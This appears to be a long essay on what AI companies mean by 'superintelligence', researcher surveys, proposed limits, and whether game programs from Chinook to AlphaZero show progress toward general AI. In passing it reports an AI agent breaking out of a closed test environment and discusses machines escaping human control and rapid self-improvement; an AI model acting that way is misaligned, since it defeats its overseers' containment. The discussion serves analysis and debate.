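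OpenAI has described superintelligence as AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", according to a news article reposted on europe.pub. Chinook would fail this test even at checkers, because a person assisted by the 2007 solution to the game could always avoid losing. OpenAI presumably means assistance from weaker systems, since people who could consult the superintelligence itself would do equally well.

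Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was a safe superintelligence. Its founding announcement did not define superintelligence, so it cannot be used to judge whether a champion checkers program qualifies.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI work under a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025. He told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight", according to Fortune (2025). A month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them reach their goals, create things and be better friends, but he did not define the term. As evidence that superintelligence was near, he wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly.

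A champion checkers program could do almost none of that. Zuckerberg used the word more loosely in a much longer letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in August 2026. He began with superintelligence "beyond human capacity" that would let people discover and invent things, but later wrote about a "superintelligent lawyer" and a "cybersecurity superintelligence". By that usage, Chinook could be called a checkers superintelligence. The comparison is a little unfair to Zuckerberg, because a good lawyer needs far wider knowledge than a board game requires.

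Zuckerberg's main concern is who will have superintelligence. One person with a superintelligent lawyer could win cases unfairly, he argues, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Checkers works this way, since two players with copies of the 2007 solution will always draw. But checkers starts from a balanced position, and lawsuits and cyberattacks may not. For computer security, Zuckerberg points to the record of open-source software, where many people can find and fix flaws. That record is some evidence about software, but it doesn't show that wide access would make courts fairer.

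Microsoft's definition of superintelligence comes closest to including a champion checkers program. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses the term in two ways. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects an unrestricted superintelligence to keep improving until it is far beyond people "across all conceivable activities". He does not want to build one, because nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would keep it safe. Microsoft is instead working on "humanist superintelligence", a set of systems that serve people, stay within limits and "tend towards the domain specific".

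His main example is medical diagnosis. He reports that a Microsoft system scored 85 percent on case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which ask doctors to diagnose a patient from a list of symptoms, and that human doctors score about 20 percent at most. He calls this a sign of progress toward "medical superintelligence".

Chinook fits much of the description. It was limited to one domain, its programmers controlled it, and it had no goals outside the game. It falls short mainly in usefulness, since Suleyman wants systems for serious problems in health and energy. Suleyman also gives a shorter definition: advanced AI that remains "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". This definition doesn't require any particular level of performance relative to humans, so a fairly weak system could meet it.

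However, Suleyman's plans are broader than his definition. He also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, work and carry the "everyday mental load", which no domain-specific system could do. Google DeepMind's researchers use "superintelligence" much more strictly, for a system that beats large teams of experts at virtually every task.

### What researchers want

Surveys usually ask AI researchers when machines will reach some level of ability, and seldom whether anyone should try to build such machines. In 2006, at a Dartmouth conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project, the organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", as the project's founders had conjectured they could. The audience included AI researchers, graduate students and a few theoreticians. Of the 123 people who answered,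 41 percent said never, 41 percent said in more than 50 years, and 5 percent said within ten years.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce that result and add their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also asked how likely it was that, within 30 years of such a machine existing, some machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions.

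| Group | Replies | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 60% |
| Participants at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 90% |
| Members of a Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 50% |

The people who worked on AGI were the most confident and the most likely to reply. About two-thirds of the 170 replies came from the two conference groups, whose events Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. The overall median of 75 percent therefore poorly reflects what AI researchers in general thought.

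More importantly, Müller and Bostrom asked researchers for forecasts, not whether they wanted to build high-level machine intelligence. When asked about its long-run effect on humanity, the most cited authors gave an average probability of 60 percent to a good or extremely good result and 21 percent to a bad or extremely bad one. Somebody with those expectations might want to go ahead, or might think a one-in-five chance of harm far too high.

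The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report, *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Given a choice of priorities, 77 percent preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 percent preferred pursuing AGI directly. But about 70 percent also opposed the idea of halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems.

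These answers are compatible. A researcher can want AGI eventually, care more about safety and usefulness in the meantime, and see no reason to stop, so the 77 percent were not rejecting AGI. People who would not make AGI their first priority seem unlikely to prioritize superintelligence, which is far beyond it, but this is an inference, because the question did not mention superintelligence. Academics made up most of the sample, so the survey is also weak evidence of what staff think at the companies that build the largest models.

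### What researchers work on

Müller and Bostrom described general AI as "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most AI research of their time. Most researchers worked on specific scientific and engineering problems, and only a small minority pursued general AI directly. The Chinook team also had a specific aim, which was to study search.

Researchers at that time did not agree on a route to general AI either. Müller and Bostrom gave their respondents a list of approaches and let them choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48 percent, while 40 percent chose artificial neural networks, 37 percent faster hardware and 36 percent large datasets. Almost 18 percent chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim".

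Work on general-purpose models, which combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, has become central to the largest AI companies. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that what is new about these models is the range of situations in which a single system can perform plausibly. Companies have reorganized around such systems. When Microsoft set up its superintelligence team, its chief AI scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other leading researchers shifted their focus to it, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

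Research can bring superintelligence closer without aiming at it. A larger endgame database made Chinook better only at checkers, but a cheaper way to train a general-purpose model can improve its programming, translation and mathematics, even if the engineer who found it only wanted to cut electricity costs. Counting the papers that mention superintelligence would therefore miss much of the work that brings it closer. It would be too broad to count every improvement to a general model, because many are ordinary product development.

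Some laboratories now use their models to build the next ones, which is the clearest sign that superintelligence is no longer just a distant guiding idea for them. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models. A company would not need such a rule if this were a rare experiment. The Dartmouth group had listed self-improvement as a topic worth studying in the abstract.

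A few very large companies are working toward superintelligence, if the word includes general systems that do not yet outperform people in every area. The claim that most AI research has this goal is harder to defend. A hospital team that trains a program to read scans is also doing AI research, and its goal is no more general than the Chinook team's.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such a system safely and keep it controllable. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, a critical article in the magazine Mindplex, put the number of signatures at more than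 30,000, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the petition's signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. Some of the best-known people in the field therefore do not want a race to superintelligence, but the petition cannot show how many researchers agree with them because it counts only supporters.

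The signatories also disagree about whether to aim for superintelligence. Bengio spoke of what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which keeps it as a goal. The actor Stephen Fry said there was no need to reach for it at all. Russell denied that the statement was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the statement's first condition but leaves out the second, under which a system that every scientist considered safe would remain prohibited if the public did not want it.

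The institute has used two definitions of superintelligence. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The statement's preamble, which the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces, has "essentially all cognitive tasks" and says that many leading companies have the stated goal of building such a system within a decade. A general-purpose model could meet the first definition years before the second, so lawmakers writing a prohibition would have to choose one. The companies' own pages are less uniform than the preamble suggests. Meta says it is building superintelligence but does not define it, and Microsoft says it does not want a system that outperforms everyone at everything.

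A champion checkers program would be legal under either wording. The institute supports "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems", which differ from what it wants prohibited mainly in breadth. Suleyman's medical system would probably count as such a tool, although he calls it a step toward superintelligence.

The institute released a US poll at the same time. In it, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported unregulated development, which the institute described as the status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, but people who want regulation may still want their country to develop superintelligence first. The 64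 percent figure is a better measure of support for the statement's first demand.

The Mindplex article called the statement "well-intentioned but ultimately futile" and the ban potentially dangerous. The usual argument that a ban would be futile is that it restrains only those who obey it. This is a serious problem for any country that acts alone, and it applies to milder rules as well. A year later, OpenAI used much the same reasoning to argue for shared limits.

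### The proposal for agreed limits

In their post of November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman set out the principles that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men wrote they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. OpenAI's stated commitment to building superintelligence is therefore conditional.

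They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models work with pieces of words.) The score depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that it gave to the n words that actually came:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the formula gives a perplexity of 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no model may go below.

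Chinook has no perplexity, because it does not predict text. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". There is a case for this, since predicting varied text well requires some knowledge of almost everything people write about. Genewein and colleagues made a similar connection when they compared text prediction with AIXI. But Legg and Hutter's warning applies to the comparison with IQ, because a test can indicate general ability in people without doing so in machines. Developers can make a model more capable by training it further to carry out tasks, without improving its text prediction.

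Perplexity also compares a model with a passage of text rather than with people, so somebody would have to decide how low a score makes a model too much smarter than humans. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend instead on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They do not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that did not.

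In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards would be a real limit if an independent body judged the demonstrations. But the proposal doesn't yet restrict anyone, because it has neither a judge nor a first threshold.

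The phrase "relative to people" raises another problem. Altman said the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow", and much of that growth is likely to come from AI. If human capability includes what people can do with AI tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it should, every new model raises the limit for the next one. Google DeepMind's researchers avoided this by fixing human technology at its 2010 level in their definition.

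The proposal continues earlier thinking at OpenAI. In a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted the public to decide the limits and goals of such systems democratically, The Decoder reported. By 2026 OpenAI also had a practical reason to want shared rules. After an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, Constantin reports. OpenAI says this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

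Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on the same day as the OpenAI post. He said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. Neither company has given up the aim of superintelligence, but both accept that the speed of the work is a choice.

### From "AGI" to "super intelligence"

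OpenAI's mission statement and the names of Meta's and Microsoft's newer teams show the change in vocabulary from "AGI" to "superintelligence". "AGI" had become an awkward word for companies. Each had its own definition, and Fletcher and Khan call these definitions "political instruments" because they direct attention to certain abilities, help justify a business model and influence what proof investors and regulators ask for.

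The term AGI also had legal consequences. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. The threshold mattered because Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI. Taken literally, it would count a checkers program as AGI if the program sold well enough, and exclude a brilliant system that lost money. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. Such disputes give a company reason to choose its words carefully. Microsoft announced its superintelligence team soon after it renegotiated the OpenAI deal, but the timing alone does not show that the contract led Microsoft to adopt the word "superintelligence".

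Another, simpler explanation is that companies need a new word for their future goal once people start to say that the old one has been reached. By 2026 some people thought that existing models had reached AGI in some sense. One was Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who compared Claude's coding with that of the company's top engineers. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, prefers the term "transformative AI", which would arrive when AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Chinook would not meet this standard because it only plays checkers.

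In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump announced that US documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). He and the White House had polled the public on social media about alternative names. *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'* (Jira, 2026) quotes his reason: "super" was "the much more accurate term". A week later, he signed an executive order to make the replacement, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

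Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already describes hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. If "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence", a program does not have to be good at anything to qualify. Samuel's 1959 checkers program did not play at champion level, but everyone considers it artificial intelligence, so simply swapping the terms would make it super intelligence.

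The confusion could matter in law. If "super intelligence" means all AI, a bill to prohibit its development would cover spam filters and checkers programs, and a bill to promote it would seem to endorse the machine that the Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A careful definition could limit the confusion, but agencies would still need another name for what Bostrom meant.

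### The charge that it is marketing

Many people suspect that "superintelligence" is mainly a sales pitch. Zuckerberg's letter of August 2026 drew this criticism more than most. Daly, a software consultant who uses AI every day, called the letter "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" in the blog post *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. The trade publication PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter's 6,542 words and none of "advertising", although Meta takes in $59.36 billion a quarter from advertising and uses that money to pay for its computers.

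A vague word suits a company that has to justify such spending. Nobody can show that Meta has failed to build personal superintelligence, since Zuckerberg never said what would count as success. Because people also use the word for lawyers, tutors and security tools, Meta could announce a superintelligence whenever one of its products became good enough at one thing. The Alberta team could have made the same claim about its checkers program in the 1990s.

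The best reason to think superintelligence is more than a brand is that companies do not usually spend money and slow their own products for a slogan. Meta is paying for data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they have accepted delays because of what their systems can do or may soon do. The most prominent opponents of superintelligence, Bengio, Hinton and Russell, have no such product to sell, and they take the aim seriously enough to want it prohibited.

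This reply answers the claim that the aim is fake, but not the claim that the word can be stretched to mean different things. A company that wanted only to sell better assistants would probably also spend heavily, and the reports of delays come from the companies themselves. The evidence supports the view that companies are seriously trying to build much more capable general systems, but it does not show that they all mean the same thing by superintelligence, or that a product with that name will be as broad as Bostrom's definition requires.

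## The case that game victories are evidence of progress

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener saw a checkers program as a warning of what machines might become. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people took this to mean that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, but Wiener thought checkers had already proved them wrong.

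### Wiener's warning

Wiener wrote that IBM's checkers programs could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer, Arthur Samuel, had put it at eight or ten hours. The simplest game programs give fixed weights to things such as captured pieces and mobility, so an opponent can repeat any trick that works. A learning program changes its weights after studying earlier games, so the trick may stop working. People who had played against the learning programs described the programs' tactics as original. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "the completely effective control" of the person who made them.

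The wider argument has four steps:

1. Machines can do a task better than the people who designed them.
2. They may also work much faster than people can follow.
3. People can correct a machine in time only if they understand what it is doing.
4. So their understanding may come too late to prevent harm.

Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but the understanding could come too late, as when a car hits a wall before the driver can react. In another of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximizes production, and its owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody wants. A machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games might win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend. Wiener advised people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

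Checkers supports the first step well but offers almost no support for the second. Samuel's program took about 30 seconds per move, its opponent could take just as long to reply, and Samuel could inspect the weights whenever he liked. The 1962 game against Robert Nealey is a better example of late understanding, since about three decades passed before Chinook's analysis showed that both sides had blundered, but in that case people had overestimated the machine.

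Wiener noticed that the checkers programs were clumsy in the endgame because they scored positions the same way throughout the game, and he suggested a separate policy for boards with few pieces. Chinook later used different weights for four phases of the game. Wiener was too generous to the chess programs of 1960, which he said played a fair amateur game. His friends expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and the chess computer Belle earned a master's rating in 1983.

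### Samuel's refutation

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* on September 16, 1960. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he defends the belief Wiener had attacked, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or lesser ones that follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

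The phrase "put in" can mean two things. Samuel put in a procedure that determined which weights would result from any given series of games. He did not put in the weights themselves or know what they would be. The abstract of his 1959 paper describes a list of features whose correct weights were "unknown and unspecified". Samuel's statement is therefore true if it means that the program and its inputs determine everything the machine does, but false if it means that a machine can produce only what its programmer already knows. Wiener needed to refute the second version.

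Samuel was right that the machine's goal came from a person, since he set it himself by fixing the term for pieces. He also had good reason to object to talk of machines escaping control, since a person who loses to a checkers program can still switch it off or rewrite it. But neither point removes the danger in the bottle factory example, where the machine does exactly what its owner specified. If a machine has only the intentions that people give it, a careless instruction becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable.

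Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s. In drafts of his reply, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of developing "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in later life. He also conceded that computers had gone far beyond what Wiener had expected in that paper. Wiener had been calm about machines then because he thought they were much too simple to rival the brain. Samuel now expected them to take over many of the tasks that Wiener had ruled out. This concession strengthens Wiener's case, because his early confidence depended on limits that were disappearing. Samuel even feared that this progress would have made Wiener more worried.

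Neither Wiener nor Samuel claimed that checkers showed that human-level machines were near. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level for a long time, and the IEEE Computer Society describes Samuel as realistic about how much remained to be done.

### Michie's remark

Thirteen years after the exchange, the British AI researcher Michie (1973) sided with Wiener on originality. He wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that Samuel's program had learned to play like a good county player, far better than Samuel himself, and that this had helped to discredit the "cruder" forms of the belief that a machine can give back only what people put into it. I. J. Good had drawn much the same lesson from the program in 1962.

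Michie chose the word "cruder" carefully, because much of what Samuel's program produced had been put into it, including every feature it could use. He described the evaluation function as a way to smuggle human knowledge "in through the back door", and saw no shame in that, because people also learn much of what they know from others.

Chinook did not learn, but it is also evidence against the crude doctrine. Its programmers chose every term in its formula, with an expert's help, and it still played far better than any of them. In the 1992 match, it saved a game that Schaeffer had given up as lost. A program can therefore surpass its designers through search alone. This makes Wiener's first step more secure but less remarkable, since a calculator also surpasses its designers at long division. That alone does not show that machines are getting closer to general intelligence.

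### What a game leaves behind

A better argument for taking games seriously is that the methods researchers develop to win them, such as ways of learning, might work on other problems, even if a champion checkers program is of little use outside checkers. Samuel wrote in 1959 that the principles behind his experiments applied to many other situations. We can test this claim by checking whether researchers later used the methods elsewhere.

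Samuel's simpler method, rote learning, showed how much a program could gain by storing results and looking them up later. By 1973 a robot system at the Stanford Research Institute stored its successful plans for pushing boxes between rooms and reused parts of them in new combinations when the situation changed. Michie presented the robot system as combining memory and search in the same way as Samuel's program, though he did not claim that its designers had got the idea from Samuel.

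Self-play has lasted longer. In 1988 Richard Sutton published a general account of temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one. If a program estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent and, one move later, at 60 percent, the first estimate was probably too low. Sutton named Samuel's checkers program as an earlier example of the method.

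Gerald Tesauro of IBM then used temporal-difference learning in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s. It played more than a million games against itself and came close to the level of the best human players, some of whom changed their opening moves after studying its play. TD-Gammon improved on Samuel's program in two ways. It used a neural network, a web of adjustable connections that can form its own combinations of features, which Samuel never got his program to do. It also corrected its final prediction in each game using the actual result, so its scores could not drift away from winning. Tesauro still gave the strongest versions some features that experts had designed.

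Programs took much longer to beat the best players at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved through self-play. A second network learned to estimate who would win. AlphaGo combined the two networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The following year, AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo.

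### How AlphaZero learned

DeepMind next made AlphaZero, a version that was not specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules, started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, which in a board game come from the result.

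AlphaZero's training repeats a loop:

1. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with a value from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). At first these numbers are meaningless.
2. The program searches from the current position by following one line of moves after another, 800 times per turn in training. At the end of each line, the network values the new position, and the program adds that value to the running averages for the moves that led there.
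3. The program plays a move, usually one that the search tried often.
4. The same network plays both sides until the game ends, which gives a result of +1, 0 or −1.
5. A training procedure adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values come closer to the results of the games.
6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

In step 2 the program has to decide which move to try next. It picks the one with the highest total of

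Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose, with invented numbers and c = 1, that the network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4. After 100 tries, A has had 75 with an average of 0.1, and B has had 25 with an average of 0.3. A's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/76, or about 0.18, while B's is 0.3 + 0.4 × 10/26, or about 0.45. The search tries B next, although the network had preferred A.

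If the search ends with 200 tries for A and 600 for B, the training targets are 0.25 and 0.75. The training procedure then tries to reduce an error score:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a), summing over every move a

Here z is the game's result, v is the value the network predicted, π(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The full version also has a small penalty for large weights in the network. If the network predicted a value of 0.2 and the player won, the error is 0.64 + 0.815, or about 1.46. A network that gave the two moves probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and valued the position at 0.5 would have an error of about 0.86.

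Like AlphaZero, Samuel's program corrected its quick judgments by comparing them with judgments from looking ahead. Michie pointed out in 1973 that choosing moves by scores backed up from a search had worked in many programs, but that nobody had formally justified the method. AlphaZero's success is further practical evidence that it works. Samuel had to fix the value of pieces in his program to keep its judgments reliable, whereas AlphaZero learned all its values from the results of games.

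DeepMind tested AlphaZero in matches of 100 games against the strongest programs it could find.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Chess players complained that Stockfish, in its first games against AlphaZero, had no opening book and had to spend exactly one minute on every move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues responded in 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, with 1,000 more chess games under fairer conditions. AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

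"Within 24 hours" understates how much practice AlphaZero had. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized processors to generate the games, and AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

AlphaZero also needed a separate training run for each game, and the network that plays chess cannot play Go. DeepMind had built a general method that produces narrow superhuman programs. People supplied the rules and decided how to represent each board. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argues that each success in machine learning depends on engineers who study the problem, choose the algorithms and work out how to connect them to the data.

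### From board games to reasoning models

Reinforcement learning later became part of the training of general-purpose models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own training method in January 2025.

DeepSeek had a model attempt the same mathematics or programming problem several times. A program checked the final answers, and the training made the steps in better-than-average attempts more likely. For example, if two of eight attempts are correct, those two earn 1 point each against an average of 0.25, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in them. One version of the model, which had no worked examples of reasoning during this training, improved from about 16 percent to 71 percent on a hard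 school mathematics competition.

This resembles AlphaZero's training, and people often compare the two, but the resemblance does not prove that one led to the other. The links between Samuel and the reasoning models vary in strength.

| Link | What connects the two | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program to temporal-difference learning | Sutton named the program as an earlier example | Acknowledged forerunner |
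| Temporal-difference learning to TD-Gammon | Tesauro used Sutton's method | Direct use |
| TD-Gammon to AlphaGo | Both learned to value positions through self-play, by different methods | Mostly resemblance |
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | The same laboratory generalized the algorithm | Direct use |
| AlphaZero to AlphaProof | Google DeepMind combined AlphaZero's algorithm with a language model that writes proofs | Direct use |
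| AlphaZero to DeepSeek's reasoning model | Both learned by trial and error with automatic scoring | Mostly resemblance |

In the preprint, Silver (2017) confirms the fourth link by describing AlphaZero as a "similar but fully generic" version of AlphaGo Zero's algorithm. AlphaProof, which is linked just as directly to AlphaZero, helped Google DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek's case fits less well with a direct line of progress from games. Its researchers tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, found that it did not scale well to language, and dropped it. Written reasoning offers far more possible next steps than a chess position does.

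People also carried ideas from games research into work on general systems. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero work, had written his doctoral thesis on Go under Sutton at the University of Alberta, where Chinook was developed. Karén Simonyan, now a leading member of Microsoft's superintelligence team, co-wrote the AlphaZero paper. Noam Brown built champion poker programs before working on o1 at OpenAI. These careers show that games research trained people who later worked on general systems, though talented researchers might have moved into that work without it.

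Reasoning models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and then improve through reinforcement learning. In this respect they are closer to the first AlphaGo, which began with human games, than to AlphaZero, which used none. Their breadth comes mainly from the writing. Research on games contributed a way to get better at tasks whose results a computer can check.

Chinook contributed almost nothing to this line of work while it was champion, because people had set its weights by hand. In 2001, however, Schaeffer and two colleagues used temporal-difference learning to set the weights in Chinook's formula, and the program played about as well with the learned weights as with those the team had spent five years tuning. The team's earlier attempts at automatic tuning had failed. The experiment, rather than Chinook's title, therefore offers some support for the learning method.

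### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton (2019) made the most influential case for drawing a general conclusion from games. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". The price of computing keeps falling exponentially. If it halves every two years, the same budget buys about a thousand times as much after 20 years. A program that searches or learns can use all the extra power, whereas a rule written by an expert doesn't improve with it.

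Sutton thought researchers kept repeating a pattern. They build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a simpler method and more computing power. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when programs also learned by playing against themselves. Sutton also saw the pattern in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, where networks that learn replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

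He advised building in only the methods of discovery, so that AI systems can find things out as people do instead of containing what people have already found. If he is right, a program that became champion through a general method is evidence about many other tasks, because the same method should also improve on those as computing gets cheaper.

Sutton simplifies the history of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* reports that the strongest chess programs before AlphaZero still used evaluation functions that human experts had refined over several decades. So although search had beaten approaches that used more knowledge and less search, the winning programs still relied on human knowledge for 20 years after Kasparov's defeat.

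Sutton's lesson is also hard to test, because its supporters can always blame a failure on too little computing power. In 1977, a program full of human knowledge outplayed Samuel's learning program. Sutton accepts that knowledge helps in the short term and sets no date by which learning has to win, so this result is consistent with his lesson.

Chinook supports about half of Sutton's lesson. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing, and Chinook used plenty of search. The endgame databases are the clearest case, since better hardware cut the time needed to compute them from years to a month. But the hand-tuned evaluation function goes against the lesson, at least in the 1990s, because Chinook won its title with the kind of expert knowledge that Sutton advises researchers to leave out.

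In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts the lesson but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for it to apply, and what researchers should do when current methods reach diminishing returns. Game victories are weak evidence of where the lesson stops applying, because games are about as favorable as a problem can be. Their rules are exact, their results are clear, and a program can practice as much as its owner can pay for. Speech and vision are stronger evidence, since programs had to learn them from recordings and pictures of the real world.

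### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Even if general methods do win, they might win slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about this since 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected gradual progress spread across many companies, because he thought ability in any field depends on a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts.

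Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of that debate. The program used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and it reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. One laboratory built it from a fairly simple design, without buying components from specialized suppliers. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never threatening a professional to being far beyond human reach, and this had not required the program to redesign itself.

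Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general intelligence and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself. Hanson could still argue that the real world contains facts that no one can learn just by thinking fast. Yudkowsky replied that relying on this would be dangerous, because even in Go, where nothing is hidden, people needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days.

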